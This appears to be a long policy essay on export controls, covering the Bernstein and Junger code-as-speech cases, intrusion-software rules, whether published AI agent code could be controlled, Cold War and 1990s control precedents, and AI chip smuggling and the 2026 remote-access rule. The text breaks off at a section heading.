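Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, invented an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish it as a scientific paper and a C program, and later also wrote it out as instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a license for all three. He sued in February 1995. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* traces the case through three rulings by Judge Marilyn Patel. In April 1996, she held that source code is speech. In December, she held that the munitions rules were unconstitutional, and in August 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department rules that replaced them.

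The government appealed, and in May 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the district court's decision. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) reasoned that cryptographers write source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians write equations. The government argued that code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, can directly control a machine. Fletcher answered that people write source code to be read, and that a computer cannot run it until another program has translated it. She added that even if code did have a direct function, its expressive side would still be protected.

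She then turned to the licensing system, which she treated as a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. American courts are especially suspicious of such rules. Under an earlier Supreme Court case, *Freedman v. Maryland*, they are allowed only if the time limit is short and definite, a court reviews the decision promptly, and the government has to go to court and prove its case. The encryption rules failed this test. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy, with no more specific standard to follow. Their 90-day deadline no longer applied once they referred an application to the President, and an applicant who lost could not ask a court to review the decision.

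Fletcher limited her ruling to encryption software in source code form, as cryptographers use it. She did not hold that all software is speech, or that the government could never restrict code. Less than five months later, on September 30, 1999, a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, withdrew her opinion. Before the rehearing, the government changed the rules, and the case went back to Judge Patel. In 2003 she ruled against Bernstein because he no longer had standing, the legal stake a person needs to sue.

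Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him he needed a license for four of the five programs he had submitted. It allowed him to export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but not an electronic copy with controlled software in it. A district court ruled for the government, finding that encryption source code was not expressive enough to deserve protection. Another district court, in *Karn v. Department of State*, had upheld the earlier munitions rules without deciding whether code is speech.

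The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed the decision against Junger in April 2000. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Boyce Martin (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that courts should also consider what the code does. He pointed to intermediate scrutiny, a test under which the government may restrict speech to serve an important interest if it can show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it "in a direct and material way". He added that national security can outweigh free speech. He did not apply the test to the encryption rules because they had just changed. Instead, he sent the case back for the lower court to decide first whether Junger could challenge the new version as a whole.

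*Junger* is therefore the stronger of the two precedents, though a modest one. It binds federal courts in four states. It establishes that source code is speech but not that export controls on source code are unconstitutional, and no appeals court ruling still in force establishes that they are.

### Why the rules changed in 2000

In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, allowed people to post unrestricted encryption source code without a license. No appeals court was requiring the government to do so at the time. The Ninth Circuit had withdrawn its *Bernstein* opinion more than three months earlier, and the Sixth Circuit did not decide *Junger* until April. These dates do not support inno3's claim that the two cases forced the change.

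Commercial pressure explains more of the 2000 rule than the Bernstein and Junger lawsuits do. American software companies had argued for years that they were losing customers to foreign competitors who could sell strong encryption freely. The rule went well beyond what Bernstein and Junger had asked for, since neither was selling a product. It also relaxed controls on mass-market encryption, in line with a decision the United States had reached with other exporting countries. The bureau wrote that it was changing the treatment of source code partly to take account of the "open source" approach to software development.

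The lawsuits still had some influence. The White House announced its plan to relax the rules on September 16, 1999, two weeks before the court withdrew its *Bernstein* opinion, so officials made that decision while the ruling against the government still stood. The government also changed the rules twice while Bernstein's case was pending, and the second change spared it a rehearing that it might have lost. Most plausibly, commercial pressure and foreign supply made the government willing to give up most of the controls, while the litigation made the ones on public source code harder to keep.

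The remaining restrictions eased gradually. For years BIS required anyone who posted encryption source code to send the agency the web address or a copy of the code. Since 2021 it has required this only when the cryptography is non-standard.

### The control on intrusion software

A later dispute concerned "intrusion software", programs that get past a computer's defenses to extract data or change how the machine behaves. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to restrict systems for creating and operating such software. The countries mainly wanted to keep surveillance products away from repressive governments.

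In May 2015, BIS proposed an American version of the Wassenaar control on intrusion software. It would have required a license for every country except Canada, with very few exceptions, and it covered technology for developing intrusion software as well as finished products. Security researchers objected that this covered much of their ordinary work. Researchers who find a flaw in a program often write code that exploits it to prove the flaw exists, then send the details to the program's maker and to colleagues in other countries. Under the proposal, many of those messages would have needed a license, and attackers could have used the flaw while the researchers waited. BIS withdrew the proposal, and in 2017 the United States persuaded the other Wassenaar countries to narrow the control.

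The rule that BIS issued in October 2021 keeps the core of the 2013 agreement. According to *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs*, BIS controls software specially designed to generate, deliver, or command and control intrusion software, along with unpublished technology for developing it. These controls do not cover the exploit itself or technology shared to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack. A license exception covers many other exports, but generally not sales to government users in China, and it does not apply if the exporter knows that someone will use the product to enter a system without permission.

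The EAR's exclusion for software and technology that are already public also applies to intrusion software. Suppose an American company built a private agent framework specially designed to run hundreds of computer break-ins at once. BIS could classify it as controlled intrusion software, and the company would need a license to sell it to a Chinese government agency. If the company instead posted the framework on a public website, this control would not apply, and the agency could download it. A tool designed for military attacks might still fall under the State Department's separate weapons rules.

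BIS thus kept the publication exclusion for software that was far more obviously dangerous than a program that compares freight prices. The researchers' objection would also apply to a broad control on agent code, because agent developers report bugs and exchange fixes across borders in much the same way.

### Whether the United States could control published agent code

Nothing in the text of the EAR prevents BIS from adding agent code to the exceptions for encryption and gun files. The introduction to Part 734 states that the part describes how far the government has used its legal authority, not the limits of that authority. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS change its rules without public notice and comment. The act also allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and the Commerce Department cited that power when it ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to restrict two of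 its models.

BIS has treated the exclusion as a policy choice before. In January 2025 it exempted open-weight models from a new control on model weights because the benefits of publishing such weights "currently outweigh the risks" (quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*). The agency has since rescinded that control, but *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the underlying legal authority remains intact.

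Treasury has less freedom than BIS because the Berman Amendment to its main sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, bars the government from restricting "informational materials". *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026), an essay on the *Harvard Law Review*'s blog, points out that the EAR are based on a different statute, which lacks that limit. A challenge to a BIS rule on published code would therefore probably depend on the First Amendment.

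The government would have a serious argument for restricting agent code. Under *Junger*, it may restrict source code because of what the code does, and an agent framework can run programs, send messages and spend money with little human supervision. The government could plausibly describe such a framework more as a tool than as expression. It could also point to the military uses of agents and ask the court to defer to its judgment on national security.

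Its opponents would reply that, of all the parts of an agent, the code most resembles Bernstein's program. An article in *Lawfare* argues that model weights deserve no such protection because, unlike source code, they serve only as instructions to a machine. That argument would still protect frameworks, because programmers write them in ordinary programming languages and read each other's work. Frameworks also contain standing instructions to the model, often in plain English, and a license requirement for publishing English sentences would be especially hard to defend. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how the law might constrain dangerous AI, Mark and Scher (2025) draw a similar distinction. They think the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, yet they regard a restriction on releasing open models as a prior restraint.

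The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that fought the encryption controls, goes further. It argued in a June 2026 article that controls on AI models raise the same constitutional problems as those on encryption, and that export controls without clear standards are easy for officials to abuse. EFF overstates what the courts settled in the 1990s, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew its ruling. Its point about standards is stronger. BIS still reviews encryption licenses by asking whether an export is consistent with "national security and foreign policy interests", the same test that Fletcher found too vague, and the 2018 statute exempts BIS's decisions from most ordinary judicial review. If BIS extended this system to public agent code, a court that followed Fletcher's reasoning would find several of the same defects.

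A narrow rule would have a better chance. BIS could define a small category, such as agent code specially designed for cyberattacks, set a short deadline for decisions and go to court itself when it wanted to block a release. The government might then be able to show a specific harm, which would be much harder with a general-purpose framework that businesses use to compare prices and answer email.

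Copies that already exist abroad weaken the case for control, both in practice and in court. In May 2013 the State Department ordered the group Defense Distributed to take its blueprints for a printable pistol off the internet, but by then people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times, Huang recounts in the *Harvard National Security Journal*. The order could stop the group from distributing more copies, but it could not recall existing ones. If BIS restricted OpenClaw, companies in China would likewise keep their copies and could share them. Under *Junger*, the government would have to explain how such a rule would materially reduce the harm.

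The government could answer that the rule was aimed at future versions. Agent software changes quickly, and a copy without new features and security fixes loses value. Hosting companies could also screen downloads. BIS already describes such a system for some encryption products, in which the website checks the address of the computer requesting the file, warns that export rules apply, and makes the user promise to follow them. BIS designed those checks to keep the products from foreign governments, and they would be much less effective against private companies. A Shenzhen firm could pass the address check by using a rented computer in Malaysia, and one successful download would supply everyone else in China.

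Chinese programmers could also maintain their own version of the code. Huawei did something similar with the open-source layer of Android, which it uses in its own operating system. Losing Google's support still hurt Huawei's phone business, so withholding a product's proprietary parts can do real damage. A general-purpose agent framework has fewer such parts, and the tests by Zheng and colleagues suggest that a firm with a strong model would lose little by switching to another framework.

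BIS would face fewer obstacles if it left public code alone and added some kinds of private agent software to its control list. Requiring a license to sell a secret program to a foreign customer interferes with speech much less than banning publication does, and there may be no copies of the program abroad yet. But under the current § 734.7, the owner could end that control at any time by publishing the code.

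## Earlier controls on machine tools, computers, satellites and centrifuges

Publishing code takes it outside US export controls. Most goods on control lists can't be exempted this way, because a buyer needs the object itself, but governments have still had trouble keeping them from rivals. Four cases are well documented: the milling machines that Japanese and Norwegian companies sold to the Soviet Union in the 1980s, the US limits on fast computers in the 1990s, the transfer of American satellites to the arms list in 1999, and the centrifuge network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

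### CoCom and the Leningrad milling machines

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris on January 1, 1950. The United States and its allies used it to agree on which strategic goods to keep from communist countries. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes CoCom as a gentlemen's agreement not based on a treaty. A government that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc needed the consent of every other member, but each government decided for itself whether to ask, and CoCom had no penalties for those that didn't. CoCom had about a dozen staff and an annual budget of roughly $500,000.

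The weakness of this system was clear by 1976, when the Cyril Bath Company, an American manufacturer, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then reversed its decision because a French company was offering similar machines. CoCom blocked the American sale anyway, since France had never admitted to its own sale, and the Soviet Union got French presses instead.

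In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four machines for cutting ship propellers. A spy ring in the US Navy had warned Moscow that American forces were tracking its submarines by their propeller noise, and a more precisely cut propeller is quieter. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), each machine was two storeys high, weighed over 220 tonnes and could control nine axes of movement at once. The four cost $17.4 million. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computers that guided them.

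CoCom's rules prohibited sales of machine tools with three or more axes. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was shipping a two-axis model to a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. No inspector questioned the application, although the model did not appear in Toshiba's sales brochures. Engineers from Japan and Norway then made six trips to the Soviet Union over eighteen months to install the machines in a shipyard, and Kongsberg signed a five-year service agreement. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four more machines, with five axes each, disguised as drilling equipment.

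Western intelligence agencies apparently did not notice this until 1985. By one account, they found out because an employee of the trading company that arranged the deal wrote to CoCom after failing to get hush money. Japan denied the American allegations in 1986 and admitted the violation only in mid-1987, according to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA analyst's recollections.

Norwegian police found that, in addition to Toshiba Machine's sales, French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*.

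A Pentagon official estimated that the Toshiba machines saved the Soviet Union seven to ten years of propeller development. If so, compliance with the export control might have held the Soviet Navy back for about that long. The official also thought the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to counter the Soviet gains. King's College London collected other estimates of that cost, ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion.

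There are several reasons to distrust the higher figures. The CIA analyst recalls that many Defense Department officials used and leaked the intelligence to argue for more spending on submarines. Soviet submarines had also begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. The Victor III class, which entered service in 1978, surprised the US Navy, while the first two Toshiba machines were in place only by December 1983. American officials also changed their minds about which machines had cut the propellers, suspecting first the nine-axis models and then the five-axis ones.

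Toshiba argued that the Soviet Union already had comparable French equipment. In the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, a government source replied that the submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in". Both may be right, because a machine can speed up a program already under way.

The controls also put companies that obeyed them at a disadvantage. Only 124 of the 214 numbered categories on the American control list matched CoCom's, according to Wrubel. In the other 90, American companies faced restrictions that their competitors in allied countries might not.

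### CoCom and Soviet computing

The best evidence that CoCom worked is that the Soviet Union never caught up in computers and microelectronics, although it tried hard to get Western technology. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a study by an expert panel with access to classified intelligence, reports that Soviet collectors met more than 3,500 requests from defense industries for Western hardware and documents between 1976 and 1980. About 70% of what they acquired was subject to export controls. Yet the United States led in 15 of 20 militarily important technologies in 1990, up from 13 in 1986, and the Soviet Union was on average at least five to ten years behind in most key areas.

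Soviet agents often obtained only one or a few units of a machine, which could solve a particular production problem but not equip an industry. Soviet engineers also copied Western designs. Their RIAD mainframes reproduced IBM's 360 and 370 series, and their AGAT personal computer copied the Apple II. A country that copies a machine already on sale starts years behind the machine's designers, who usually have a newer design by the time the country's factories can make the copy.

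But a persistent gap does not prove that export controls caused it. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, attribute most of the gap to the Soviet system itself. They note that the gap did not close when the United States relaxed its controls in 1969, and that even studies designed to measure the controls' effect found no substantial evidence of one. In their account, central planning gave factories little reason to innovate, and imported machines arrived without the engineers, managers and suppliers needed to use them well. AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* reports that Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found that 85% of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand.

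The relaxation of 1969 is a weaker test of the controls than it seems, because the allies kept special limits on computers throughout the détente that followed. AFSA regards Moscow's persistent lobbying against the controls as perhaps the strongest indirect evidence that they worked. The lobbying shows that Soviet officials found the controls burdensome, but it does not show how many years they lost. Export controls and the failures of Soviet industry are compatible explanations for the lag, because a country that could not make good chips had to import them, and CoCom limited what it could import. Most likely, the controls helped preserve a Western lead that Soviet industry's own failures had largely created.

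The controls on microelectronics also had gaps. In 1987 the CIA found strong but inconclusive evidence that Toshiba itself had been transferring important chip technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. The Japanese government denied this. By 1990 the Soviet Union could legally buy personal computers made entirely in Taiwan or South Korea, which did not belong to CoCom. CoCom's members removed most personal computers from their control list that year.

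### Speed limits on computers in the 1990s

CoCom closed in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, gives members no veto over each other's sales. The United States kept controlling exports of fast computers, which can help design nuclear weapons and break codes. It measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which engineers calculate from a machine's design rather than from its performance on a real problem.

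In January 1996 the US government removed license requirements for most exports of computers with speeds up to 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) and sorted countries into four tiers. Johnson (2000), testifying for the General Accounting Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, said the third tier contained 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exports to military buyers in these countries required a license at a lower computer speed than exports to civilian buyers.

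Commercial computers soon exceeded the limits. Under a law for fiscal year 1998, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a third-tier country any computer above 2,000 MTOPS. The government raised that level to 6,500 in January 2000 and planned to raise it to 12,500 that August. In January 2002 the President announced that the control threshold would rise from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The new threshold was 95 times the 1998 notification level.

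Countries could also get around the limits legally by linking many slower computers and dividing the work among them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) judged the control system ineffective because it covered individual machines and could not stop countries from combining uncontrolled ones. Linked computers are slower at problems whose parts must constantly exchange results, so they did not replace every supercomputer, but they were good enough for many uses. The components were also easy to find, since any manufacturer could build a computer from commercial processors.

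It is hard to say how much delay these limits caused, partly because the government never defined success. In May 2000 GAO told Congress that officials had not clearly explained which security interests the limits were supposed to protect. The government justified the 2002 increase by predicting that machines with 32 Intel processors would soon flood the market, and by pointing to linked computers. GAO found the increase "not adequately justified", as IT World Canada's *GAO* reports, even though it also thought the existing limits did not work. These findings are consistent, because officials could not use a bad measure to work out where a better limit should be.

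### American satellites on the arms list

In 1998 Congress moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's list to the State Department's list of weapons. It acted after accusations that American companies had helped China improve its rockets while investigating failed launches. The change took effect in 1999 and covered all satellites, parts and related equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market*.

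Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control American weapons exports, a foreign satellite with even one listed American part needed US permission to go to another country, including for launch. European manufacturers responded by removing those parts. In the early 2000s the French company Alcatel announced an "ITAR-free" satellite, which a customer could launch on a Chinese rocket without US permission. Alcatel's market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, according to The Space Review. Foreign companies also learned to make their own radios and star trackers, which measure which way a satellite is pointing. An American engineer quoted in Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) thought they would not have done so if the United States had remained an open supplier.

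Estimates of the loss to American industry vary with what they count. American manufacturers won 75% of contracts for commercial geostationary satellites from 1995 to 1999, but only 38% in the first seven months of 2000, according to Via Satellite (2000). Figures from the Satellite Industry Association put the American share at 61% in 2000 and 41% in 2005. An aerospace trade group, quoted by Breaking Defense, estimated $21 billion in lost revenue between 1999 and 2009. Issue Number One, a student journalism site, gives nearly the same sum, but as an annual loss. The annual figure can't be right, because satellite manufacturers worldwide earned less than $10 billion in 1999.

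The telecommunications industry slumped in the same years and ordered fewer satellites, so the new rules were not the only cause. The slump alone would not explain why American companies lost share to European ones, though Alcatel might have grown somewhat anyway. The Space Review's estimate, $2.5 billion to $6 billion since 1999, is well below the trade group's.

None of these figures measures the effect on China. The rules probably made it harder for Chinese rocket companies to win Western customers and kept American engineers out of their launch investigations. But ITAR-free satellites weakened the first effect within a few years.

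The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (April 2012) concluded that most communications satellites could safely leave the arms list. Congress restored the president's power to move them, and most returned to Commerce's list in 2014, although Congress kept the ban on sending them to China. The change did not bring back lost customers, and William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, had already called the loss of market share permanent in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011).

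### The Khan network

A gas centrifuge spins uranium at great speed to separate the kind that reactors and bombs need. In the early 1970s A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch company affiliated with Urenco, a European enrichment consortium, and stole centrifuge drawings. He took them to Pakistan and bought the parts abroad, exploiting weak European and Japanese controls, as The Dispatch (2021) recounts. From the mid-1980s, his network sold centrifuge technology to countries including Iran, Libya and North Korea.

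The drawings were easy to copy, but the centrifuges were hard to reproduce because each has to be almost perfectly balanced and a weapons program needs thousands of them, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nonproliferation* explains. The network therefore spread production over several countries. According to *Nuclear Black Markets*, testimony to Congress from 2007, it supplied Libya by buying machine tools in Europe and shipping them to Malaysia, where a factory made components that then went through Dubai. At least one supplier did not know what it was making.

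Fitzpatrick, in *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks*, notes that this trade was often not explicitly illegal, because the network exploited loopholes in national rules. He counted at least 30 foreign companies and middlemen. Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman who supplied Khan, claimed to have worked with perhaps 1,000 European companies, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists repeats that figure. However, Slebos had reason to make his trade sound ordinary. Some suppliers were in countries that belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members had agreed to control nuclear exports (Albright and Hinderstein, 2005).

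Export controls did not stop Pakistan or North Korea from building nuclear weapons. But having a centrifuge design did not let a country enrich uranium quickly. Iran bought centrifuge drawings in 1987 and did not announce that it had enriched uranium to reactor grade until April 2006. Libya had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its program in December 2003, two months after officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts from the Malaysian factory. Not all of this delay was due to the controls. Iran suspended enrichment for part of the period under diplomatic pressure, and Libya lacked skilled engineers.

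Controls on centrifuges cost exporters little, because centrifuges have few legitimate buyers. The controls' failure did more harm, leading to new nuclear programs and years of diplomacy and sanctions. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every country to adopt controls against nuclear trafficking. Khan was by then under house arrest in Pakistan, but parts of his supply network were still active in 2007, according to Time's *A New Nuke Black Market for Iran?*.

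### Which features carry over to chips and software

| Feature | Milling machines | Fast computers | Satellites | Centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of suppliers** | A few firms in Japan and Western Europe | Many, using commercial processors | A few in the United States and Europe | Few for complete designs, dozens or more for parts |
| **Ease of copying** | Hard | Easy to match by linking slower machines | Hard, but Europeans replaced American parts within years | Drawings easy, working machines hard |
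| **Visibility of transfers** | Large machines, hidden by false papers | Low | High | Low, because parts went through several countries |
| **Need for continuing support** | High | Low | High | High |
| **Agreement among allies** | Formal, but poorly enforced | Weaker after CoCom closed | Low | Formal, with uneven national rules |

Advanced AI chips have the features that made milling machines and centrifuges controllable. Few companies can make them, and a stolen design is of little use without a factory. But a server full of chips is much easier to hide than a 220-tonne milling machine, and smugglers can send it through third countries, as Khan's network did with centrifuge parts. Limits on the speed of each chip also have the main weakness of the 1990s computer limits. Developers already train large models on thousands of linked chips, so a buyer can use more of the slower ones and spend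 more on electricity and equipment.

Agent frameworks have almost none of these features, since they are easy to write, copy and maintain. Agreement among allies would help little, because one public copy in any country is enough to keep a framework available. The satellite case is the closest precedent for what might follow a ban. Foreign firms would replace the American part, and could do so much faster than Alcatel did because no factory would have to change.

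Model weights are as easy to copy as Khan's drawings, but much quicker to put to use. Iran spent almost two decades turning drawings into reactor-grade uranium, while a company with enough chips can run a stolen model as soon as it has loaded the file. The United States also cannot count on the organizational problems that kept Soviet offices from using their photocopiers. Levin and colleagues see some of the same weaknesses in China, but judge its companies generally better at using American technology than the Soviets were.

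Agents that rely on hosted models depend on continuing support even more than milling machines did. The Leningrad shipyard could keep cutting propellers after Kongsberg's engineers left, but these agents need the provider to process every request.

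## Controls on AI chips and on renting them abroad

BIS first required licenses to send advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It has revised the controls many times since, often because companies had found a legal way around the previous version. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the chips at home have obtained them through smugglers and foreign subsidiaries, or have rented time on chips in other countries. Renting was generally legal until November 19, 2026, when a new rule began to restrict it.

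### How BIS measures a chip

BIS sets many of its limits in total processing performance (TPP), a measure it defined in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). An AI model does most of its work by multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the results. TPP depends on how many of these steps, called multiply-accumulates, a chip can perform per second, and on the length of the numbers in bits:

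TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length)

The formula includes a factor of two because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The H100, which the American chip designer Nvidia introduced in 2022, can perform about 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824.

The H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but each 8-bit operation counts half as much, so the score is almost the same. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

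Like the MTOPS figure of the 1990s, BIS's TPP measure is a theoretical speed, and it ignores memory. To write each word, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, so memory speed often limits how fast an agent can work. The H200, a later Nvidia chip, can run more agents than the H100 because its memory delivers data about 43% faster, but the two chips have the same TPP.

### Four years of changing rules

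The October 2022 rule covered chips that combined a processing speed equivalent to at least 4,800 TPP with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with two models for China, the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but kept the processing speed. A year later BIS dropped the connection test. It also added some less powerful chips with a high TPP for their size, because a buyer could combine several of them.

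Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the H20, with a TPP of only 2,368. In April 2025 the US government told the company it needed a license for that chip too. BIS can impose such a requirement on a single company through a notice called an is-informed letter. In July Nvidia said the government would grant the licenses after all.

In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. A month later, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set out a worldwide licensing system with different terms for different groups of countries. Chip companies and American allies protested, and in May 2025 the new administration said it would not enforce this "AI Diffusion Rule".

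In January 2026 the government loosened the controls on China itself. Until then, BIS generally presumed it would refuse licenses for advanced chips. It now considers applications case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its newer Blackwell chips do not.

Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), a company's total shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. For example, if Nvidia had supplied 200,000 H200s to American users, it could send at most 100,000 to China. The Chinese buyer must screen its own remote customers, and an independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States. Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues (2026), in *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*, point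 out that chips made abroad would presumably incur a 25% import tariff on their way to the laboratory. Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan, so the US government would collect this tariff on chips that are only passing through the country.

### Smuggling

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Even the low end would be enough for a large AI company. The wide range shows how little people outside the trade know about its scale.

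Prosecutions give firmer numbers for a small part of the trade. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, including some that the company tried but failed to export. A month earlier, prosecutors in Florida had charged four people with sending 400 older A100 chips to China through Malaysia.

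A larger case began in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and at least $510 million worth went on to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. If prosecutors are right, this supply chain moved several times as much as the Texas company did, which suggests the largest diversions go through established server companies and their customers.

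American officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia chips to China, as Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed and says some of the chips may have gone to China. According to a headline in The Information, Nvidia's sales to China through a relationship with a Megaspeed executive exceeded $7 billion. The $12 billion covers everything Megaspeed bought, so it is hard to compare with the $7 billion and does not measure smuggling. Singapore was still investigating the company in mid-November, according to Stan (2026) in *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*.

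### Purchases by subsidiaries

A Chinese company could also buy chips through a subsidiary in another country and use them there. To close this route, BIS began in November 2023 to require a license for any buyer with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China or another Country Group D:5 country. But the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) explains. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters had reason to wonder whether the requirement for subsidiaries still applied.

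BIS took a year to answer, in guidance issued on May 31, 2026, that the requirement predates the Diffusion Rule and still applies. However, BIS (2026) did not order legitimate data centers to stop using chips they already had. Hogan Lovells notes that this includes chips that arrived without a valid license, and that data centers may keep using their chips only until BIS gives further notice.

There is no good public count of the chips that subsidiaries bought during that year. Prosecutors may also find such sales harder to pursue than smuggling, because a seller could argue that it took the May 2025 announcement at face value.

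### Renting chips abroad

A company can rent chips abroad without using a smuggler or a subsidiary. Under BIS's 2009 opinion, American rules did not stop a data center in Malaysia from renting chips to a Chinese company that could not have bought them, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

In November 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* traced one such arrangement. Nvidia supplied Blackwell chips to Aivres, a California server maker partly owned by the Chinese company Inspur. Aivres sold 32 racks of servers to Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company, which arranged to rent them to INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. Each rack held 72 chips, so INF Tech would be renting about 2,300 chips. Inspur was on the Entity List, but Aivres was not, and the sale and rental appear to have been legal under the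 rules then in force.

The same arrangement would probably need a license today. At a conservative 36,000 TPP each, 2,300 of these chips provide nearly 83 million TPP, about seven times the limit BIS set a year later.

### What § 744.24 requires

The rule of November 19, 2026 adds a new § 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations. It concerns remote access, but it requires a license for supplying chips to a data center that will rent out too much computing power to certain customers, not for the renting itself.

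The license requirement applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers of advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, and related software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Morrison Foerster warns that sellers can't rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made goods with little American content, so building a controlled chip into a foreign-made server does not remove the requirement.

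Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the chips are for a data center that will provide a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. In BIS's regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement by deliberately not asking. BIS expects suppliers and data centers to investigate who owns and controls their customers.

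The rule applies to data centers in any country. It mainly affects those outside embargoed countries, since shipments to China already needed a license, although Johnson describes it as covering data centers in embargoed countries.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The limit applies to a single data center or to several that are "linked", meaning they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. An operator that served Chinese customers with 500 H100s in Malaysia and 500 in Thailand would be below the limit at each site, but above it if the sites were linked. Morrison Foerster suggests that such operators consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

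A data center operator can also need a license after its chips have arrived. Suppose a Japanese operator imports 2,000 H100s for local customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai. The chips don't move, but BIS treats the new use as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a license even if it had nothing to do with the original export.

Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies before publication have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for growing data centers, which will want newer chips, but less so for operators that already have all the chips they need.

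BIS will review license applications case by case. It has also exempted commercial recommender systems, which online stores and social networks use to choose what each person sees. This exemption could matter a great deal to Chinese internet companies with many users abroad. But a chip that ranks videos can also run a language model, so the data center's operator would have to know how its customer was using the chips.

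### Licenses for five more countries

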